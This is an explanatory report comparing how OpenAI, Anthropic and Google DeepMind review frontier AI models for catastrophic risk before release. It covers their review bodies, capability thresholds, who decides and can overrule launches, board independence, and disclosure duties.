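# Who reviews frontier AI models before release at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

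## What are the three review bodies, and who sits on them?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build some of the world's most capable AI models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before releasing a new model, each company tests whether it could help someone cause a catastrophe, and people inside the company judge the results. At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) does this. At Anthropic, one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), does it together with the chief executive. At Google DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) does it.

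The three review bodies are different kinds of body. The SAG is an advisory committee that makes recommendations to executives, who then decide. The RSO is an officer who personally takes part in the decision. The RSC is an ethics and safety review council that is several years older than the other two, and catastrophic risk is only one of the things it reviews.

### Thresholds, safeguards and system cards

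Each company has published its own rules for testing its most capable ("frontier") models for severe risks and deciding what protections they need. These frontier safety frameworks are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF).

Only very large harms count as "severe". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Neither category includes harms like a chatbot giving bad legal advice.

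Biological weapons are the standard example of why companies set capability thresholds. A model that is very good at biology will be useful to a drug researcher, but it might also help someone with a little laboratory training make a pathogen. The company therefore decides in advance how much help would be too much, and that limit is the capability threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with what the tools available in 2021 could provide, so repeating what a search engine would have found that year does not count. Anthropic uses almost the same threshold and gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic background. OpenAI also has a higher threshold, "Critical", for a model that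 could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could run the whole process through laboratory equipment with no human involved.

To judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI's testers ask it about five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea and acquiring materials to release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. They use a variant of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do. They run automated tests first, and OpenAI sets in advance the score on each test that counts as a warning sign. Slower "deep dives" can follow, such as laboratory studies or sessions in which outside experts try to draw out dangerous answers.

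The tests don't give a clear yes or no, so a review body has to interpret the results. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people keep finding better ways to draw out those abilities after release. It also treats the scores as one input to a "holistic judgment".

A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold if it has adequate safeguards, which are measures that keep a dangerous ability from causing harm. For biology, the company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor use to catch people who get around the refusals, and limit the least restricted version to users it has vetted. Anthropic also runs separate programs, called classifiers, that screen for dangerous material, and it pays outsiders who find ways past them. Both companies protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)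 from theft, because a thief could run the model without the company's monitoring. The reviewers then estimate the residual risk, the danger that remains with these safeguards in place.

The public learns about these reviews mainly from system cards, which report on a model's tests and safeguards and usually come out at release. Google calls its version a model card. For major releases, OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact or summarise this information. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of launches, that assesses all its in-scope models together.

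The terms have changed, and the launches of 2023 to 2025 fall partly under older ones. In the first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) graded models from "low" to "critical" in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version dropped the two lowest grades and the persuasion category. Anthropic used to work with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that grew stricter as models grew more capable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put the next level's protections in place in time. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it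 recommends for the whole industry, and it uses the ASL label mainly for protections it already has in place.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. On 18 December the company adopted its first Preparedness Framework, which created the SAG. OpenAI did not link the two events in the framework. It said it was acting because the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk had fallen far short of what was needed, and because it wanted a group to help executives and the board "be best prepared for the safety decisions they need to make".

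The SAG is cross-functional, meaning its members come from different parts of the company. OpenAI (2025) also called it cross-functional in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, and two months later the second version of the framework described it as an "internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders". So its members are senior insiders who serve on it alongside their ordinary work.

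OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, appoints the SAG's members and chair. The 2023 rules also call for consultation with the board. Membership rotates every year, though Leadership can reappoint people for continuity, and OpenAI expected the chair to rotate too. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a finding by the SAG may rest on the chair's judgment after hearing the other members.

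A Preparedness team separate from the SAG runs the tests, and under the 2023 rules it sent a monthly report to the SAG, Leadership and the board. Under the 2025 version, the SAG's work starts well before any launch. It approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a particular ability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers a borderline model. It then reads a Capabilities Report on a model's test results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If so, it reads a Safeguards Report and can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose something stronger. In both versions, OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" and leaves the final decision to Leadership.

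The 2023 framework describes how people join the SAG and how long they serve, but neither it nor the 2025 description of the group names the chair or any members.

The Preparedness Framework is still in force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). That August, OpenAI applied the Preparedness Framework to a forthcoming model called Astra and concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, sits above the SAG and Leadership and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, oversees safety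 and security practices across all of OpenAI.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic promised to appoint an RSO in the first version of its policy, in September 2023, about three months before the SAG was created. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post first. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over with the policy update of October 2024, according to the technology site AI Productivity, while McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer.

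It is unclear whether Kaplan still holds the post in December 2026. The governance section of the current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, defines the RSO as "a designated member of staff" without naming anyone. It also doesn't specify who designates the RSO, whereas OpenAI has fairly exact rules for filling the SAG.

The policy is much more specific about the RSO's duties. The RSO approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and makes sure the work gets enough resources. The RSO also makes judgment calls about what the policy means and proposes changes to it. Anthropic has issued nine versions, five of them in 2026. Staff who think the company has broken the policy can take their concerns to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. A complaint about the RSO must reach a board member.

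The RSO has more authority than the chair of the SAG, who passes a recommendation upward. Under version 3.4, the CEO and the RSO together approve each Risk Report and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside Anthropic's management that elects a majority of the board.

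### Google DeepMind's two councils

The RSC predates the idea of a frontier safety framework. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), written for the British government that autumn, reported that the council had been meeting regularly for more than five years. It therefore began in 2018 or earlier, around the time Google introduced its AI Principles, the general ethical commitments that the council exists to uphold.

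The council's remit is broad because of those origins. Under the AI Principles as they stood in 2023, Google's staff were to consider social benefit, unfair bias, privacy and scientific quality as well as safety, and some uses, including weapons, were ruled out. The council applies the principles to research, projects and collaborations of all kinds, so it can review a scientific partnership with no link to bioweapons as well as a new Gemini model. Neither the SAG nor the RSO has as broad a remit. But a review against general principles need not depend on a capability threshold, so a favourable one gives an outsider less information about any particular catastrophic risk.

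According to the 2023 account, a team called Responsible Development and Innovation works with a model's developers on an Ethics and Safety Assessment. It covers the model's risks, benefits and planned protections, and they update it during development. The RSC reads the assessment alongside the test results, then recommends whether development or release should proceed, and on what conditions. Sometimes the process produces a new protection. Google DeepMind gives the example of SynthID, its tool for watermarking AI-generated material.

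A rotating group of senior leaders sits on the council, with the aim of representing different teams and functions. The company did not explain in that account who chooses them. It names Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King as co-chairs. King's title was Senior Director of Responsibility in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page lists her as Vice President, Responsibility.

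Google DeepMind has a separate council for extreme risks, the AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the council as analysing the risks of such systems, recommending safety measures and working closely with the RSC. The council's subject matter is closer to the SAG's than the RSC's is. It also seems fairly new, as Google DeepMind advertised in spring 2024 for the council's first operational hire, who would help define how it worked.

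Both councils appear on a company web page that looks current but is undated, so the names may be out of date. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, in what *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) described as a major restructuring after model delays and a string of prominent departures. Ibrahim, King and Legg are the last leaders named in Google DeepMind's own descriptions, and the web page does not show whether all three kept these roles after the restructuring.

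| Body | Year | Form | Members | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | 2023 | Advisory committee | OpenAI leaders from across the company, rotating yearly; the framework gives no names | OpenAI Leadership, in consultation with the board (2023 rules) |
| Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) | 2023 | Single officer who decides jointly with the CEO | Sam McCandlish, then Jared Kaplan from October 2024; present holder unconfirmed | Not specified in the policy's governance section |
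| Responsibility and Safety Council (Google DeepMind) | 2018 or earlier | Ethics and safety review council | Rotating senior leaders; last known co-chairs Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Not specified in the company's 2023 account |
| AGI Safety Council (Google DeepMind) | By spring 2024 | Advisory council on extreme risks | Last known leader Shane Legg; other members not named | Not specified in the company's descriptions |

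## Who decides whether a model is released, and who can overrule the decision?

In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive or a designee made the final decision on a release, and the board could reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together and told the board before going ahead. Google DeepMind required approval from an internal body but did not specify which one. Anthropic and Google have since rewritten their rules, and Google now describes a "Launch Review forum" as the group that approves new models.

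Following one hypothetical model through each company's procedure makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at biology. Its scores pass some of the company's warning levels, but it also makes mistakes that could ruin an attempt to grow a pathogen. The testers doubt it could guide a novice through every step of making a known biological weapon, but they can't rule it out. The company wants to release the model to the public next month.

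### OpenAI: the SAG advises and Leadership decides

Under the April 2025 rules, OpenAI staff compile the test scores into a Capabilities Report and submit it to the SAG. Because the scores reached the warning levels, the SAG can ask for a deep dive, such as a laboratory study, or find that the model has crossed the High threshold. If the scores had stayed below those levels, the SAG could have found that the model was not High and recommended nothing further.

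If the deep dive is inconclusive too, the rules leave the SAG to make a judgment on all the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, "out of an abundance of caution". The 2025 rules did not require this, so the SAG could have cleared the invented model without breaking them.

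If the SAG treats the model as High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff therefore write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, matches each one to a safeguard, gives evidence of how well the safeguard works, and estimates the remaining risk. For example, a user might trick the model into answering a request it would otherwise refuse. Staff might address this with a monitoring system and measure how quickly they can block a newly discovered trick. They can reuse much of this work if an earlier model needed the same protections.

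The SAG can now recommend release, ask for more testing or propose a change, such as offering the model only to vetted users at first. OpenAI Leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. Leadership also decides whether to accept the residual risk, and it can decide without the SAG. OpenAI made this explicit so that the SAG could not "filibuster" a launch by withholding its advice.

The framework still bars Leadership from releasing a High model without sufficient safeguards, but among the executives, Leadership makes the final decision on whether they are sufficient. If the SAG found the safeguards too weak and Leadership disagreed, releasing the model would follow the procedure. A release would break the framework only if Leadership itself thought the safeguards inadequate, which outsiders would find very hard to establish.

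OpenAI's board can reverse Leadership's decisions or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from Leadership, but only the full board can overrule Leadership. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has written an equivalent power into its framework. However, OpenAI's 2025 rules do not require Leadership to tell the SSC about a particular release beforehand, so the board might use its power only after the model is public. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

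The 2023 framework was stricter on this point because reports went to Leadership and the board at the same time, so the board would have had the case for the invented model while Leadership was deciding. The SSC may well see the same reports today, but the current text no longer guarantees it.

OpenAI also changed its requirements for release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the first framework, which allowed a model to be released only if it was graded "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and developed further only if it was graded "high" or lower. This meant rerunning the dangerous-capability tests on the safeguarded model. OpenAI called this approach "flawed" in 2025 and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard. The change makes sense because a determined attacker may still get around the safeguards of a model that refuses every test question. But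 it is easier to hold executives to a score than to a judgment that safeguards are sufficient.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to the 2025 procedure for deployment decisions but adds duties for models covered by Californian and European law. OpenAI must document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, drawing on the SAG's recommendations, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The framework also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees these risks for EU purposes, but OpenAI does not explicitly give it the power to stop or reverse a launch.

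### Anthropic: the CEO and the RSO decide together

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, from May 2025, staff had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. The invented model would therefore have needed the ASL-3 protections, the stricter set required at this threshold, and further tests to confirm that it did not need the level above.

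The CEO and the RSO made every important decision in this process. Staff first sent them a Capability Report, and they decided whether the company had shown that the model fell short of the threshold. Staff then sent them a Safeguards Report, and they decided whether the protections met the standard. For a public release, the standard required adversarial testing to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help from the model consistently. The CEO and RSO also expected to consult people inside and outside the company before high-stakes decisions, although in ordinary cases the feedback was mainly meant to improve later assessments.

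If they decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) "before moving forward". Both bodies would therefore have known about the invented model before the public got it, which OpenAI did not promise its own board. But Anthropic's policy did not set a waiting period or give either body a veto. A board can usually restrain or replace a chief executive, and the LTBT elects most of Anthropic's board, but using these general powers would be a slow way to stop one launch.

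If the ASL-3 protections were not ready by next month's deadline, the CEO and RSO could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as passing biology questions to a less capable model. They also had to share this plan with the board and the LTBT. If no interim measure was good enough for a model already in use, Anthropic had to replace the model with a weaker one. If it could not protect the weights adequately, it had to delete them. Anthropic expected to need these steps only rarely.

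#### If the CEO and the RSO disagree

Neither version 2.2 nor the current version 3.4 has a rule for disagreements between the CEO and the RSO, such as a tie-breaker or a step that sends the dispute to the board. Both versions give the decision to the CEO "and" the RSO, and both list approving deployment decisions among the RSO's duties. The natural reading is that a release needs approval from both, which would give the RSO a veto that the SAG lacks, but Anthropic has not written that down. A footnote in version 2.2 adds to the uncertainty because it has the company follow the judgment of the RSO "or" the CEO where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, without specifying whose judgment would prevail.

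In 2025, an RSO who lost such an argument had one formal way to take it to the board, since the RSO had to notify the board promptly of any breach of the policy that posed a material risk. In version 3.4, the company as a whole has a similar duty once it has substantiated a report of a breach. Neither duty helps much if the CEO and RSO disagree about how dangerous the model is, because then it isn't clear that anybody has broken the policy.

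#### What changed in 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, ties the formal review to the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and no longer to individual launches. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive a report, and the decisions based on it, only after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, though the policy asks these two officers to share them "promptly".

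The launch date now matters a good deal for the invented model, because each report covers the models publicly available on a set date, up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released the model the day after that date, the report might leave it out, and the next one could be about seven months away. Two other rules partly make up for this delay. The RSO still has to approve relevant deployment decisions, and if the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish a separate analysis when the model launches. In 2025, the CEO and RSO had to send the board the Capability Report before release, but the current policy does not require them to do the same with this analysis.

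The LTBT may still hear about the model early. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief it regularly on model training, test results and safeguards, and the LTBT can request an outside review of a Risk Report. These powers give it better access to information than it had before, but they don't let it stop a release.

Under the policy, either the board or the LTBT can block a decision by the CEO and RSO to develop or release a model in only one case. Anthropic may argue that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks, which it calls a "marginal risk analysis". If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report. A veto is sensible here because this kind of reasoning is most tempting under commercial pressure. But the policy doesn't say who decides whether the argument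 played a "major" role, and the CEO and RSO themselves are best placed to judge that.

### Google DeepMind: from three councils to an unnamed "governance function"

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) set out two approvals that the invented model might need. The company calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and sets "alert thresholds" below them as an early warning. The invented model has passed an alert threshold, so staff would analyse how close it was to the Critical Capability Level and draw up a response plan, which could include putting the release on hold.

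One or more "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve this plan. Google DeepMind listed its AGI Safety Council, the RSC and the Google Trust & Compliance Council as examples, joined by "and/or". The RSC might therefore have approved this model's plan on its own, with other bodies, or not at all.

If staff concluded that the model had reached the full threshold, they also had to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards make the model safe enough. General release could go ahead only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" found the argument adequate. The framework gives no examples of such a body here. It also lacks a rule like Anthropic's for a model that staff cannot clear, so the outcome for the invented model would depend on whether they judged it to be over the threshold or only near it.

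Google DeepMind removed this partial list of bodies less than eight months later. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, released that September, drops the sentence about the three councils and assigns the review of safety cases to an "appropriate governance function". The current version, 3.1, is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April 2026. As of July, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page listed nothing newer.

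In version 3.1's three-sentence section on governance, Google DeepMind describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive", with clearly allocated responsibilities, several kinds of review and procedures for escalating problems, but does not name any body or job title. Elsewhere, the document says that the "appropriate governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable before the external release of a model that has reached a threshold. The same unnamed function can let a small group of trusted testers use a model before the usual capability assessment.

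*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of GovAI's team, calls the update an improvement overall but points out that readers still can't tell who may block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. This is a serious gap in a document about severe risks. A company can have a strict internal process without publishing it, but then nobody outside can tell whether a particular launch followed it.

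Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, gives the clearest statement about who decides. According to the report, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews model launches and "approves model releases". Applications built on the models go through separate reviews. The forum may be the "governance function" in version 3.1 of the framework, but the framework never mentions the forum. Google's description of the forum does not cover who sits on it or who can overrule it.

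In the same passage, Google described a separate body from the AGI Safety Council, called the AGI Futures Council. Its members come from Google's senior management and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It advises both groups on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety. This gives some Alphabet directors a regular forum to discuss extreme risks, but Google does not describe the council as approving or reversing releases.

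On paper, the RSC now has only an advisory role. As of 2026, no published rule requires its approval before Google releases a model. In the company's 2023 account, the council made recommendations about release, and in early 2025 it was one of three bodies that might approve a response plan. The current framework does not mention it, and neither does Google's description of how it approves launches. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page still describes the council as advising teams on their most important work. The council may have a lot of influence inside the company, and its members may also sit on the Launch Review forum.

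### What if a rival has already released something worse?

Suppose a week before the planned launch, another company releases a model that is just as good at biology and rarely refuses. Anyone who wants dangerous help can get it there. Holding back the invented model, or adding expensive safeguards, would now seem to protect fewer people. All three companies' rules allow for this situation, but with very different conditions.

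OpenAI treats weakening its safeguards in response to a rival as an exception. The company must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It may then require weaker safeguards only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it publicly acknowledges the change, and if its own safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. The last condition matters most because without it, two companies could keep lowering their standards in response to each other. A rival's behaviour can also affect an ordinary review, because the SAG considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

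Anthropic's clause in 2025 was looser. It could apply when a rival was merely about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, provided it acknowledged the overall danger and made a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate. It did not promise to stay safer than the rival. The clause is a footnote to the rule on changing the policy, which suggests the board would have had to approve any such reduction.

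In 2026 Anthropic reversed this arrangement. It previously had a fixed standard that it could lower if rivals were careless. It now sets out what it expects to achieve regardless of what other companies do, and promises more under certain favourable conditions. If it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all the rivals at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary. Neither promise covers a model whose only worrying ability is in biology, but Anthropic plans to keep protections for such a model at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do.

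Anthropic argues that a careful company that pauses alone may let the least careful ones set the pace, and may lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. This argument has some merit, but the new promises depend on knowing how advanced and how careful other companies are, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that information. A company in a race also has a strong incentive to doubt that it is far ahead.

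Under the September 2025 and April 2026 versions of Google DeepMind's rules, reviewers may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models as an ordinary part of their assessment. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. That reasoning about added risk is reasonable, but the company does not have to disclose that it relied on it, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, or get more senior approval. Of the three companies, Google DeepMind has the rules that make it easiest to release the invented model on the grounds that another company has already released a similar one with weaker safeguards.

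### Who recommends, decides, receives notice and can reverse

| Rules | Recommends | Decides | Receives notice | Can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (April 2025, still in force) | SAG | OpenAI Leadership, with or without the SAG | SSC has "visibility" and can require reports; no fixed moment before release | Board |
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 (May 2025) | Staff, in the Capability and Safeguards Reports | CEO and RSO; no rule for a disagreement | Board and LTBT, before release | Nobody specified |
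| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | Staff draft the Risk Report | CEO and RSO; board and LTBT must also approve if a comparison with rivals' risk plays a major role | Board and LTBT, after approval of the Risk Report | Nobody specified |
| Google DeepMind, FSF 2.0 (February 2025) | Not specified | Response plans: bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, RSC and/or Google Trust & Compliance Council. Safety cases: an unnamed body | Not specified | Nobody specified |
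| Google DeepMind, FSF 3.1 and Google's 2026 account | Not specified; the RSC advises teams generally | Launch Review forum approves model releases; an unnamed "governance function" accepts residual risk | Not specified | Nobody specified |

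## How independent are the reviewers, and what can outsiders check?

None of the three review bodies is independent, because their members work for the company whose products they review. The public mostly sees what the company chooses to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have boards that are somewhat independent of management, and in 2026 both began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Google has described much less of either arrangement.

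### Why insiders might go easy on a launch

The executives whom the SAG advises appoint its members and decide each year whether they stay. A member who recommends delaying a model is asking those same executives to give up revenue. Google DeepMind has a similar problem, since the RSC's last known co-chairs include the chief operating officer, whose main job is running the organisation.

Reviewers may also lose money by holding back a valuable model, because AI companies usually pay senior staff partly in stock. Anthropic is the clearest case because both known holders of the RSO post are co-founders. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic went public in November, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on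 20 November, which makes each holding worth roughly $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the remaining 20% would be worth about $4 billion for each founder.

An RSO who co-founded Anthropic and shares control of it can probably refuse the CEO more safely than a member of OpenAI's SAG can. Anthropic's reviewer therefore depends less on the CEO than OpenAI's reviewers do, despite having a larger financial conflict.

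The usual argument for using employees as reviewers is that only insiders have the access and knowledge to do the work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model will miss some of the worst dangers. A model might cause harm while staff are using it internally, long before release, and the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test from outside. These are good reasons to give reviewers deep access, but they support using employees only if a company can't give outsiders the same access. In 2026, Anthropic started giving outsiders roughly that access.

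Boards also oversee the reviewers, so it matters who sits on those boards and who appointed their members.

### How independent are the boards?

OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an independent board committee in September 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members: Zico Kolter (chair), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. None of them was an OpenAI executive. The company said its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a launch.

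OpenAI did not say in that announcement who chooses the committee's members or what financial stakes they may hold. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so its members have a different role from the SAG's. But if Leadership supplies most of their information, they may never hear about a problem Leadership has missed or played down.

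Anthropic has published more about the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). In 2023 it described the five trustees as "financially disinterested" and said its board had chosen the first group after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. However, they must consult Anthropic's directors and CEO about appointments, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as outside counsel. The trustees can ask for any information reasonably relevant to their work, but the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

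The rule against financial interests applies to current trustees. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of the job affected his decisions as a trustee. Still, trustees are less independent if they can expect to move into senior jobs at the company they oversee. By late October, Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs held four of the trust's five seats.

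#### What the share filing changed

Anthropic's October 2026 share filing set out who controls the company now that it is public. The trust holds a single share that lets it elect a majority of the board, with no expiry date. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders can therefore almost never outvote the founders. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' control ends once the number of founders in that company has been below three for 90 days. Google and Amazon hold mostly non-voting shares, so Google has a financial interest in a rival but little formal say over its launches.

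This protects the reviewers from shareholders who want faster releases, but does little to protect them from the founders, who include the CEO and both known RSOs. Anthropic also uses a stock exchange exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the CEO's sister, on the board committee for nominations and governance, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to the SSC is a board committee on safety and risk. Its two members, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, don't work for Anthropic.

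The trust also has to fill its seats to keep its majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, as of 7 October, one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the CEO entitled to break ties. If the two groups had split on a safety question, the CEO, whom the trust's directors were supposed to oversee, could have decided the vote against them.

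It is also unclear how easily shareholders could weaken the trust. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. The 2023 descriptions predate the founders' special share, so they don't show whether that share's votes count towards the supermajority. According to loops, the trust agreement itself was still not public in early October. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article from the Wall Street Journal, called the trust opaque and reported that it can stop company decisions. Under the RSP, the trust can stop a release only where a comparison with rivals plays a major role.

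Google has not described a comparable overseer. Some of Alphabet's directors sit on the AGI Futures Council, but the council only advises. Alphabet's board can restrain Google's management, as any parent company's board can, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't rely on that general power alone.

### What the companies disclose

The three companies' own commitments differ most on whether anyone outside the review can learn what the reviewers thought.

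| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a release | Promised for major releases | Given in Risk Reports, with a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model | Model card; no specific promise to give reasons |
| Reviewers' own recommendations | Staff can request a summary; no promise to publish | No promise to publish a disagreement between the CEO and the RSO | Not specified |
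| Redactions | May redact or summarise | Publishes a redacted Risk Report | Not specified |
| Staff access to reports | Summary on request, without highly sensitive details | Under the 2025 rules, summaries for staff and fuller versions for a smaller group | Not specified |
| Reporting a breach | Company policy on raising concerns | The RSO or another executive; a board member if the complaint is about the RSO | Not specified in the framework |

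If Leadership overruled the SAG, the public might never find out, but OpenAI's rule on staff access would let employees ask for the SAG's recommendation and compare it with the decision. This only works if employees feel safe asking. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to tell the public when a reviewer objected to a launch, which is probably what an outsider would most like to know.

Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing its own mistakes. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its policy during the first year:

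- It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model.

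Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The missing techniques seem the most serious to methodologists, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, whereas a three-day delay hardly matters. Anthropic's fixes also deserve some scepticism, because a company that reviews its own compliance can decide that the rule was the problem. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse, and concluded more generally that the policy needed to be more flexible.

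A policy that Anthropic released internally in February 2026 and published in March added new ways to report breaches, and lets employees ask informally whether something might be one. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. The gap had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

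### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of these voluntary promises legal requirements. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why. The law bans retaliation against employees who report serious dangers and requires an anonymous internal channel for them, so Google must have one even though its framework doesn't mention one. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for these companies.

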